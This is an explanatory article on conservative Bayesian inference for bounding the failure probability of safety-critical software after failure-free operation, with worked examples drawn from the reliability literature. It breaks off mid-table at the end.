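# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims from failure-free operation

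## Why a long run without failures proves less than it seems to

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging how reliable a system is after it has operated for some time without failing. Bayesian methods combine new evidence with an assessor's earlier beliefs, which the assessor normally has to state as a complete probability distribution. In CBI, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London developed the method. They intend it for systems whose failure can kill people, such as the protection systems of nuclear reactors and self-driving vehicles.

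The usual estimate of a failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. For a system that has never failed, this estimate is zero, whether the record covers ten attempts or ten million. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that this figure is probably optimistic. A clean record is still evidence of reliability, but how strong that evidence is depends on the length of the record, the conditions in which the system ran, and what there was reason to believe at the start.

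### Demands and the probability of failure

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a reactor protection system, for which a demand is a set of circumstances, arriving as sensor readings, in which the system must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. For a vehicle, a demand could be a journey or a mile driven. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it meets in use. Its value, written q from here on, is unknown.

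Uncertainty about when software will fail calls for probabilities, whatever its cause, even though software does not corrode or wear out like physical parts. Software fails because of design faults, which are mistakes present from the first day, and a program that mishandles a certain input will do so every time until someone corrects the fault. Some engineers conclude that probability does not apply, since the program is either right or wrong. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, replies that the sequence of failures is still uncertain, because nobody knows when an input will next trigger a remaining fault.

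The pfd therefore depends on where the program is used as well as on its code. The operational profile lists how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. Suppose a program has a single fault, which makes it fail on one kind of demand. If that kind makes up 1 in 2,000 demands at one plant and 1 in 50 at another, the same program has a q of 0.0005 at the first plant and 0.02 at the second.

Direct evidence about q therefore has to come from operational testing, either by running the system on demands drawn as they would arise in use or by observing it in use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines such testing by a random process that produces test cases with the same probabilities as actual use. In practice, the number of tests for each class of demand should be proportional to how often that class occurs (Bishop and Povyakalo, *Deriving a frequentist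 conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). A tester who deliberately picks awkward cases may well find more faults, but those tests are no longer a sample from which to estimate q.

The usual model treats demands as Bernoulli trials, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Each demand ends in success or failure, the chance of failure is the same q every time, and earlier outcomes have no influence on later ones. The probability of n demands in a row without a failure is then

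(1 − q)^n.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, dispute this for software, arguing that most programs carry information over from one run to the next. They imagine a program with a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong output. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, and no statistics on the successes would have given any warning. Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and then fails on leap day 2020.

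Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the model's conditions. A trial needs a defined starting state, a triggering input and a definite outcome. If the device clears its memory before each trial, a counter cannot build up towards overflow. A date that the software has never processed is a new input, and past success on other inputs gives no confidence about it. The reply is sound, and it also shows where the simple model is safe to use. A reactor shutdown device that resets itself after every command fits well, and Littlewood and Wright add that real demands on such a device are far apart in time. A car on a motorway fits less well, because each mile resembles the last. Bishop and colleagues consider the model a tolerable approximation there if mishaps are rare. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically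 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how a conservative analysis can include doubt about independence.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose a regulator wants assurance that q is no greater than some bound p. If q were in fact larger than p, the chance of n demands without failure would be less than (1 − p)^n. The tester can make this chance as small as desired by choosing a large enough n. Let C be the required confidence, for example 0.99. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the classical test length:

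n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000, the numerator is ln 0.01 = −4.6052 and the denominator is ln 0.999 = −0.0010005. The ratio is 4,602.9, so the system must handle 4,603 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright studied the problem because a utility company had offered its regulator this kind of demonstration for a reactor protection system, with 5,000 demands from a simulator and no failures allowed.

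In this sense, 99% confidence means that a system that misses the target has at most a 1 in 100 chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 99% probability of meeting the target.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the formula simplifies to about 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 3/p at 95%. A bound ten times stricter therefore needs a test ten times longer, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% makes the test only about 50% longer.

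| Bound on the pfd | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, have a failure rate per hour instead of a pfd. With a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), so by the same reasoning, confidence C requires t = −ln(1 − C)/λ hours without failure. For 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in a billion per hour, t is 2.996 divided by 10^-9, or about 3 billion hours. One copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000 years without failing. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives the same figure in an annex that Daniels and Tudor reproduce.

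Civil aviation requires some systems to have a probability of catastrophic failure of no more than one in a billion per hour, because regulators want such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it looks. Over thirty years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it amounts to a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

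### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 explain why testing cannot support claims at this level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a failure probability of 1 in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10^10 hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

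They did find an exception. The length of the test depends on the number of inputs the system must process correctly, so enough testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can exercise quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing to reach the same target, and a system that receives one a month needs 16 days. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second and gain nothing from this. A protection system that acts only a few times in its life is much better suited to this kind of testing, at least where a simulator can produce realistic demands quickly.

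Both papers also examined methods that engineers had proposed for avoiding long testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the record of debugging. Testers run the program until it fails, correct the fault, run it again, and project the trend of lengthening intervals between failures. But reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to an experimental program and extended it to the aviation target, assuming ten inputs a second. According to the curve, reaching the target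 would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Another concern for safety-critical systems is that the latest correction may have introduced a new fault.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions failed on 1 input in a million, and if they failed independently, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also could not establish independence at the level that matters. If joint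 failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and the estimate based on independence could still be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

A good record on past projects is not enough to establish extreme reliability either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced an ultra-reliable system in each of n attempts. If nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, the probability that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would be a lot for any one method, yet they leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics cannot make up for the shortage of evidence. Some systems do reach extreme reliability, but their owners find this out only after a very large amount of use.

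Readers have often taken the paper to set a fixed ceiling, typically a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Looking back on it after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they did not propose one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They also report that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Once a test is long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each response right or wrong can be trusted.

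### Adding what was believed beforehand

If testing alone is too weak, an assessor has to use other evidence, such as how the developers worked, how simple the design is, and what analysis of the code found. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with a test record. The assessor expresses the earlier evidence as a prior distribution f(q) over the possible values q of the pfd. After n demands without failure, the assessor multiplies the density at each q by (1 − q)^n, the chance of that run if q were the true value, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The resulting posterior distribution moves almost all the probability on high values of q to low values.

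The posterior yields a prediction as well as a bound. Future reliability is the probability of no failure over the next m demands, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, write it as a ratio of two integrals over q from 0 to 1:

future reliability = ∫ (1 − q)^(n+m) f(q) dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n f(q) dq.

The simplest prior is the uniform one, with f(q) = 1 everywhere, which textbooks often offer as a picture of ignorance. The integral of (1 − q)^N from 0 to 1 is 1/(N + 1), so the ratio becomes

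(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 1,000 failure-free demands, the probability of surviving another 100 is 0.91, another 1,000 is 0.50, and another 10,000 is 0.09. For long records, the probability is close to 1/(1 + k), where k = m/n is the ratio of future to past operation. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent for continuous operation from a flat prior on the failure rate. After t0 hours without failure, the probability of surviving t more is t0/(t0 + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. An assessor who starts from that prior and wants a median time to failure of a billion hours must first observe a billion hours without failure.

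Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% probability that q is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than the 4,603 the classical test requires. Yet the same posterior gives only an 82% chance that the system will survive the next 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Wright warn that 99% confidence in a bound does not settle how the system will perform. There is still a 1% chance that q lies between 0.001 and 1, and the bound alone gives no information about where.

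The uniform prior also represents ignorance poorly. It assigns a probability of 1 in 2 that the system fails on more than half of all demands, and 1 in 1,000 that q is below 0.001. No one who held those beliefs would submit a protection system for licensing. Real assessors know more than this, but they may not know enough to make up for a short test.

Littlewood and Strigini searched the gamma distributions, a standard family of priors, for those that would give a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of failure-free testing. Before the test, one such prior already put the probability of surviving a million hours at 0.458. The test raised it to 0.5. Other priors in the family started even closer to 0.5. A short test barely changes a belief about the distant future, so nearly all the final confidence must be present before the test and needs its own justification.

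### Why a complete prior is hard to justify

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of values that q might take. An engineer may have good grounds for one or two of these probabilities but not for the rest. The common advice is to choose a convenient mathematical form for the prior and adjust it to fit. The usual choice for a pfd is the beta family, which Littlewood and Wright also use and which includes the uniform prior.

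The choice of prior can matter as much as the data. Consider beta priors with density proportional to q^(a−1), where a smaller a puts more weight on small values of q. After the same 1,000 failure-free demands, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is 0.50 with a = 1 (the uniform prior), 0.71 with a = 0.5, and 0.93 with a = 0.1. To defend 0.93 over 0.50, an assessor would have to justify both the value of a and the smooth shape that the formula imposes between the points anyone had considered.

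Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do every day. A specialist in critical software has direct experience of comparatively few products. Hardly any of those had a pfd close to 1, and the good ones failed too rarely for anyone to learn their true pfd. The industry has not systematically collected figures from similar products to make up for this, so an expert's curve is unlikely to be accurate. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a set of slides on autonomous vehicles, Strigini complains that the usual advice asks engineers to "pretend they know more than they do", and warns that the resulting errors can be seriously optimistic. The weak premise is harder to notice because the arithmetic that follows it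 may be correct.

CBI starts from a partial prior, which is a few probability statements about the pfd that the engineer can defend. One such statement might be a 90% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, or a 50% probability that the software contains no relevant fault. Many different curves satisfy these statements, so the analysis searches all of them and reports the one with the worst implications for the question at hand. Several versions had appeared by 2013, and Strigini and Povyakalo list earlier results that start from the average pfd, from a confidence level in an upper bound, or from a combination that includes some probability of perfection.

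The bound holds for any prior consistent with the stated beliefs, so no one has to justify a full prior distribution. But it depends on those beliefs being right. If the 90% should have been 60%, the bound may be too optimistic, and the method cannot detect the mistake.

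## How a worst-case bound is found

The simplest worst-case calculation concerns a program with a single fault. In normal use, the fault causes failures at a constant but unknown rate of r per hour. The developers run the program for T hours and correct the fault immediately if it causes a failure. They want to know how high the failure rate could be afterwards.

A fault that fails often will almost certainly show itself during the T hours, and the developers will remove it. A fault that hardly ever fails will probably remain, but it will do little harm. The most troublesome fault lies between these extremes. A fault of rate r has a chance e^(−rT) of causing no failure in T hours, so its average contribution to the failure rate after that time is

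r e^(−rT).

The derivative of this expression is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero at r = 1/T. The largest possible contribution is therefore 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a run of 1,000 hours, the figures are:

| Failure rate of the fault, per hour | Chance that it remains after 1,000 hours | Average contribution to the later failure rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
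| 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.00007 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

The bound applies to an average over many programs. If each had a fault with the worst rate of 0.001 per hour, the fault would survive in 37% of them, which would go on failing at that rate, while the other 63% would never fail again. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives the same limit for separate demands. After T demands, the worst fault fails on 1 demand in T + 1, and its average contribution is just under 1/(eT).

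### From one fault to N faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, build on a result that they first published in 1996. If a program contains N faults at the start, its expected failure rate after T hours is at most

N/(eT).

The bound assumes that the operational profile stays the same, so that each fault keeps a constant rate. The faults must cause failures on different inputs, so that their rates can be added. Developers must correct each fault at its first failure, without affecting the other faults. If they need d failures to correct each fault, the bound rises to Nd/(eT).

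For a program with five faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 5/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.000184 failures per hour, which is about one failure in 5,400 hours. The formula uses no failure data, so the developers could calculate this bound on the day of release. Extreme targets are still hard to reach, because even a program with a single fault would need 368 million hours of use to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours.

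The difficulty is finding N. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, estimate it by tracing how many faults each stage of development introduces and how many each check removes. For example, if programmers make 10 faults per thousand lines and three successive checks each catch 70% of the faults that reach them, 0.27 faults per thousand lines remain. On a safety-critical project of about 1,500 lines, Bloomfield and Guerra found that code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults present, whereas most of the published industry figures they collected were between 70% and 90%. A review that catches 30% leaves three and a half times as many faults as one that catches 80%, so an estimate based on industry figures could have made N much too small. They warn that a conservative model does not necessarily give conservative results.

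Other assumptions can fail too. Bishop applied the bound to field data from a commercial teleswitch, setting N at 50% more than the number of faults reported. The product's reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use, perhaps because it had moved from field trials into full service. The bound does not cover such a change in how a product is used. In separate work, Bishop and Bloomfield tighten the bound by also assuming that a program's fault rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve.

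For a small program, the expected number of faults may be less than one. If 9 out of 10 such programs are free of faults and the tenth has a single fault, the expected number is 0.1. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.1/(eT), and the chance of surviving any future period, however long, is at least 0.9. Bishop and Bloomfield show that using the expected value of N is still conservative when N is uncertain.

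N/(eT) is a forecast made before the program runs. It averages over programs in which testing exposes the fault and programs in which it does not. An assessor who has already seen T hours without a failure knows more than this. If the program certainly had one fault at the start, the fault is still there, and its rate r could be anything. If the chance of a fault was 0.1, Bayes' theorem gives an expected failure rate of

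0.1 r e^(−rT) / (0.9 + 0.1 e^(−rT)).

The largest value of this expression is about 0.039/T, slightly above the forecast's limit of 0.037/T. To draw a conclusion from a failure-free record, the assessor therefore has to search for the worst case after applying Bayes' theorem, as CBI does.

### Why one point per interval is enough

An assessor who uses CBI usually divides the possible values of the pfd, q, into a few intervals and gives the probability that q lies in each, rather than counting faults. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% probability that q is at most 0.0001. The other 10% lies somewhere between 0.0001 and 1. The system handles 1,000 demands without failure, and a regulator asks for the probability that q is at most 0.001.

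Nobody can check all the priors that satisfy this belief one by one, but each leads to an answer of the same form, a ratio of two averages over the prior:

posterior probability = average of f(q) / average of g(q).

Here g(q) is the probability of the observed record if the true value is q. After n demands without failure, g(q) is (1 − q)^n. f(q) is the probability of both that record and the event being assessed. For the event "no failure in the next m demands", f(q) is (1 − q)^(n+m). For the event "q is at most 0.001", f(q) equals g(q) for q up to 0.001 and zero above that.

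If a permitted prior gives the answer φ, then the average of f(q) − φg(q) over that prior is zero, by the definition of φ. Within any one interval, the average of f − φg cannot be less than its lowest value there, so moving all of the interval's probability to the point where that value occurs cannot increase the overall average. After the same move in every interval, the overall average is zero or negative, which means that the new prior's answer is φ or less. Every prior that spreads probability within the intervals can therefore be replaced by one that uses a single point in each and gives an answer at least as bad, so finding the worst case requires searching for only a few numbers instead of through infinitely many curves.

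Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a general version of this result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, had proved it for claims that q is below a required bound, and their solution answers the regulator's question. The 90% belongs at 0.0001, the highest value allowed, where a clean record supports it least. The 10% belongs just above 0.001. There it counts against the claim, and the tests have as little power to rule it out as possible. The worst-case probability that q is at most 0.001 is then

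0.9 × 0.9999^1000 / (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) = 0.957.

The 10% cannot lie exactly at 0.001, because the claim would then be true. Permitted priors can get arbitrarily close to 0.957 but cannot reach it. Salako and Muhammad point out that worst-case priors are often limits of this kind.

With the same beliefs, 95% confidence requires 830 demands without failure, compared with 2,995 for the classical test. If the prior probability that q is at most 0.0001 is only 10%, the conservative method requires 5,710. It can therefore require less or more testing than the classical method, depending on how strong the prior belief is. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for autonomous vehicles. They also point out that no amount of testing would justify a claim stricter than 0.0001 in such a case, because the stated belief allows the whole 90% prior probability to lie exactly at 0.0001.

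### Finding the points

Earlier papers on CBI had solved one problem at a time, with methods that could seem unrelated. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for the probability of no failure in the next m demands, with any number of intervals. For a clean record, the function to make as small as possible in each interval is

(1 − q)^n × [(1 − q)^m − φ].

It is positive at q = 0, falls to a single lowest point, and then rises to zero at q = 1. Setting its derivative to zero puts the lowest point where

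(1 − q)^m = φ × n/(n + m).

Salako and Muhammad call this point an attractor, because in the worst case each interval's probability is as close to it as the interval allows. The probability is at the upper end of an interval wholly below the attractor, at the lower end of an interval wholly above it, and at the attractor itself in the interval that contains it.

The position of the attractor depends on φ, the answer being sought, so one guesses φ, places the points, calculates the ratio, and uses the result as the next guess. In 1967, W. Dinkelbach published a method of this kind for minimising ratios. The procedure stops at a fixed point, where the calculated ratio equals the guess. Salako and Muhammad prove that the problem has exactly one such solution. The procedure converged quickly in every case they checked numerically, but they leave a proof of convergence for more general CBI problems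 to future work.

For the system with 1,000 clean demands, suppose the question is whether it will survive another 1,000. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Guess φ = 1. The attractor is where (1 − q)^1000 = 0.5, which is q = 0.00069. The 90% goes to 0.0001, the upper end of its interval, and the 10% goes to 0.00069.
2. With these two points, the probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands is 0.8814.
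3. Take 0.8814 as the new guess. The attractor moves to 0.00082, and the probability becomes 0.8810.
4. Another round leaves the first four decimal places unchanged.

The worst-case survival probability is therefore 0.881, the lowest that any prior consistent with the stated belief can give. The uniform prior gave 0.50 for the same record, but the assessor here started with a much stronger belief.

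Leaving the shape of the prior open can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands required. Salako and Muhammad took a uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three intervals, divided at 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. For a 99% probability of surviving 46 more demands, the full uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without failure, and the worst case requires 46,861. The worst case requires more because its prior puts the probability of a high q at one value that only a long test can rule out, while the uniform prior spreads it across all the high values, most of which a short test rules out. If the assessor can justify probabilities for more and narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the result from the full prior.

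Failures in the record make the solution more complicated. After s failures and n successes, the probability of the record is proportional to q^s(1 − q)^n, which is zero at q = 0. A second special point, a repeller, now appears at a lower q than the attractor. The worst-case prior places the probability in each interval below the repeller at the interval's lower end, and the probability in each interval between the two points at its upper end. For the interval that contains the repeller, the assessor has to try both ends.

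The worst case always places the lowest interval's probability at q = 0, where a single failure eliminates it. In the running example, one failure would eliminate the whole 90%. The remaining 10% could then lie arbitrarily close to q = 1, so the worst-case chance of future success would be zero, however many successes had been observed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this shows the stated beliefs are too weak to support any claim after a failure, and they reject the complaint that the result is too conservative. To avoid a bound of zero, the assessor needs at least three intervals and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

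### Why the worst case changes with the question

In the running example, three questions about the same system have three different worst-case priors. All three priors have 90% of their probability at 0.0001 and differ only in where the other 10% lies.

| Question after 1,000 clean demands | Worst place for the 10% | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is it that q is at most 0.001? | Just above 0.001 | 0.957 |
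| How probable are 1,000 more demands without failure? | 0.00082 | 0.881 |
| What is the average value of q? | 0.00114 | 0.000139 |

In the worst-case prior for survival, q is either 0.0001 or 0.00082. An assessor who used that prior to answer the regulator's question would report with certainty that q is below 0.001, but the correct worst-case probability is 0.957. Zhao and colleagues show that such mistakes always err towards optimism, because the worst-case prior for a question is by definition the permitted prior that gives the lowest answer.

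The worst-case prior also depends on the data. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that before any testing, this prior puts all the doubt at q = 1, where the system always fails. One successful demand rules that out, and the worst point moves down. For survival of the next 1,000 demands in the running example, the worst point is 0.00082 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.00029 after 5,000. An assessor therefore has to repeat the search whenever the record grows.

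Using the figure from one claim to calculate another is also risky, with one exception. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that treating the worst-case average of q as its true value does not overstate the probability of future survival. In the example, this gives (1 − 0.000139)^1000, or 0.870, which is below the true worst case of 0.881. Bishop and colleagues advise against the calculation because the prior that is worst for the average is not the one that is worst for survival. The reverse calculation is unsafe, since converting 0.881 back into a single pfd gives 0.000127, which is lower than the worst-case average. Strigini and Wright also show that their result can fail for a system of several components, each with its own uncertain pfd.

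The proof implies that, for a given average q, greater uncertainty about q makes survival more likely. If q is certainly 0.001, the system has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the average is the same but the chance of survival is 57%. An expert who gets the average right but is too sure of it will therefore underestimate the chance of survival, which is less dangerous in a safety decision than overestimating it.

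A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an optimistic conclusion. In the running example, the assessor could put the 90% at q = 0 and the 10% at q = 1, the worst possible value. A system with q = 1 would fail at once, so a single success rules that value out and leaves the assessor certain that the system will never fail.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of this mistake that engineers could easily make. New software replaces an old product and is certainly at least as reliable. Using the old product's distribution as the prior for the new one makes the prediction after failure-free testing too optimistic, even though the choice seems cautious. Suppose the old system's q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, and the replacement reduces the higher value to 0.001 but leaves the lower one unchanged.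 After 1,000 clean demands, the old distribution gives an average q of 0.00010, while the correct distribution gives 0.00036. The tests practically rule out 0.01 but leave considerable doubt about 0.001. As with a single fault, the dangerous values are high enough to matter but low enough to pass the test.

### Relation to robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians were studying sets of priors well before CBI. James Berger, Michael Lavine and others had developed robust Bayesian analysis by the early 1990s. It examines how far a conclusion changes when its inputs change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by Salako and Zhao, places CBI in this tradition, and CBI shares some of its mathematics. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that robust Bayesian statisticians had already studied more general forms of their optimisation problem.

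A robust analysis calculates both the highest and the lowest posterior value over the set of priors, and a small gap between them means that the choice of prior hardly matters. In the running example, the probability of surviving the next 1,000 demands ranges from 0.881 to 1, which a statistician might call sensitive to the prior. In CBI, only the lower figure matters, and the assessor asks whether it is high enough. The system passes if the safety case requires 0.85, despite the wide gap, but fails if it requires 0.95, even though many permitted priors would support the claim.

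Salako and Muhammad also relate this rule to decision theory. The regulator can accept or reject the system, and judges acceptance by its worst expected result over all the permitted priors. This is a special case of the conditional Γ-maximin criterion, which selects the action whose worst expected result is best. Imprecise probability theory works with similar sets of distributions, and it also lets assessors state a range when they cannot justify a single number. For example, an assessor could say that the probability of q being at most 0.0001 is between 85% and 95%. Salako and Muhammad suggest extending CBI to allow such ranges, because even a few exact probabilities may be more than the evidence supports.

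Taking the worst case over priors does not protect against a wrong statistical model, such as one that treats dependent tests as independent. Salako and Zhao contrast their conservative treatment of this problem with the statistician David Draper's earlier approach to model uncertainty, which does not guarantee a conservative result.

### Priors that nobody holds

In the running example, the worst-case prior for survival puts all its probability on two values of q, 0.0001 and 0.00082. No engineer believes this about a real system, so it seems odd to base a safety decision on such a prior if Bayesian inference is supposed to start from what the assessor believes.

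Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, here a 90% probability that q is at most 0.0001. The worst-case prior is one of many distributions that satisfy them, and it shows how bad the conclusion could be. The reply is convincing within its limits. The assessor only has to admit that the stated evidence does not exclude a q of 0.00082, not believe that q has that value. Anyone who finds the worst-case prior absurd must have a further belief that rules it out, and should state and defend that belief.

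Bishop and colleagues concede that their constraints can omit beliefs that experts hold. With only the 90% statement, the worst-case average of q never falls below 0.0001, even after millions of clean demands. Most engineers would expect such a record to justify a lower figure, and they would probably agree that q has some chance of being well below 0.0001, even if they could not describe how that chance is distributed.

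Stating more beliefs makes the result less pessimistic. If the assessor can also defend a 50% probability that q is at most 0.00001, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands rises from 0.881 to 0.929. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between getting a less conservative result and having to justify more prior knowledge. Beliefs about very small values of q are the hardest to justify, because experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to give a probability that a simple, thoroughly verified system has no faults at all.

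## Bounding the failure probability when a safety claim may be wrong

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For a single component, the conclusion is often that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than some figure, such as 1 in 1,000. Engineers who analyse the whole plant or aircraft then use this figure in their own calculations as if it were certain. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines whether this is safe when the experts behind the figure have some doubt about it.

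One example is the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. At one stage, experts seemed to reason that because they were reasonably confident the probability of failure on demand was below 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat this weaker figure as true. It was not clear how much confidence they had or how much they needed. The IEC 61508 standard does not help, because it ties its safety levels to ranges of failure probability without stating how confident an assessor must be that a system falls within a given range.

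### The bound before any operation

Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most y, so x is the doubt about this claim. The plant engineers need the probability that the system fails on its next demand, which is the average of the pfd's possible values, weighted by how probable the expert considers each one. For example, if the pfd were equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003, the probability of failure on the next demand would be 0.002.

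The expert has stated only one belief, so the worst case makes the average as high as that belief allows. The probability 1 − x goes to y, the top of its range, and x goes to 1, where the system always fails. The average is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For a claim of 1 in a million held with 90% confidence, the bound on the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1, or 0.1000009. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a billion lowers the bound only to 0.1000000009, while raising the confidence from 90% to 99% lowers it to about 0.01.

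Since the formula is symmetric in x and y, the bound can never be smaller than the doubt. To get from a claim of 1 in 10,000 to an average of 1 in 1,000, an expert needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. The Sizewell reasoning is therefore valid in principle, but it requires much more than reasonable confidence. For aviation's target of 1 in a billion, the doubt would have to be below 1 in a billion.

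*New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) applies the formula to a newly approved system, given 90% confidence that its pfd is no worse than 1 in a million. Regulators and passengers should then put the risk of the first mission between almost zero and about 0.1. The upper bound is this high because the stated belief, taken alone, leaves a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and doesn't limit how high the pfd could then be. It doesn't mean that one new aircraft in ten crashes on its first flight, since each aircraft type has a definite pfd, which is probably very small.

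*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar argument about scientific estimates of rare catastrophes. A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is correct, and that argument may contain errors in its theory, model or calculation. In a safety case, x has to cover all these errors, including overlooking a hazard.

Few safety cases quantify the doubt about whether their claims are true. Bishop and his co-authors suggest that treating a verified claim as true is simpler and that commercial and political pressures favour it. They also acknowledge that pretending to be certain might protect the approval process from some kinds of corruption. People may also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy when that probability is uncertain.

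The worst-case average is easy to use in a larger calculation, which was its original purpose. If a reactor needs its protection system once every ten years on average and the worst-case average pfd is 0.01, the expected rate of failed shutdowns is at most 0.001 a year. Multiplying the worst-case averages of two backup channels can underestimate the probability that both fail. If each average is 0.1, the product is 0.01, but both channels could fail together with probability 0.1 if their safety arguments rely on the same mistaken assumption.

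### The bound after failure-free operation

A single success rules out q = 1, so the doubt x moves down from there to some point z above y, while the probability 1 − x stays at y. After n demands without failure, the average pfd is

h(z) = [y(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + zx(1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n].

As with a single fault, the worst z lies between the extremes. Setting the derivative to zero gives its position,

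z = h + (1 − h)/(n + 1),

where h is the bound itself. The most damaging pfd that the system could still have is therefore about 1/n above the bound.

Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for a claim of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000:

| Failure-free demands | Bound with 90% confidence in the claim | Bound with 99% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 |
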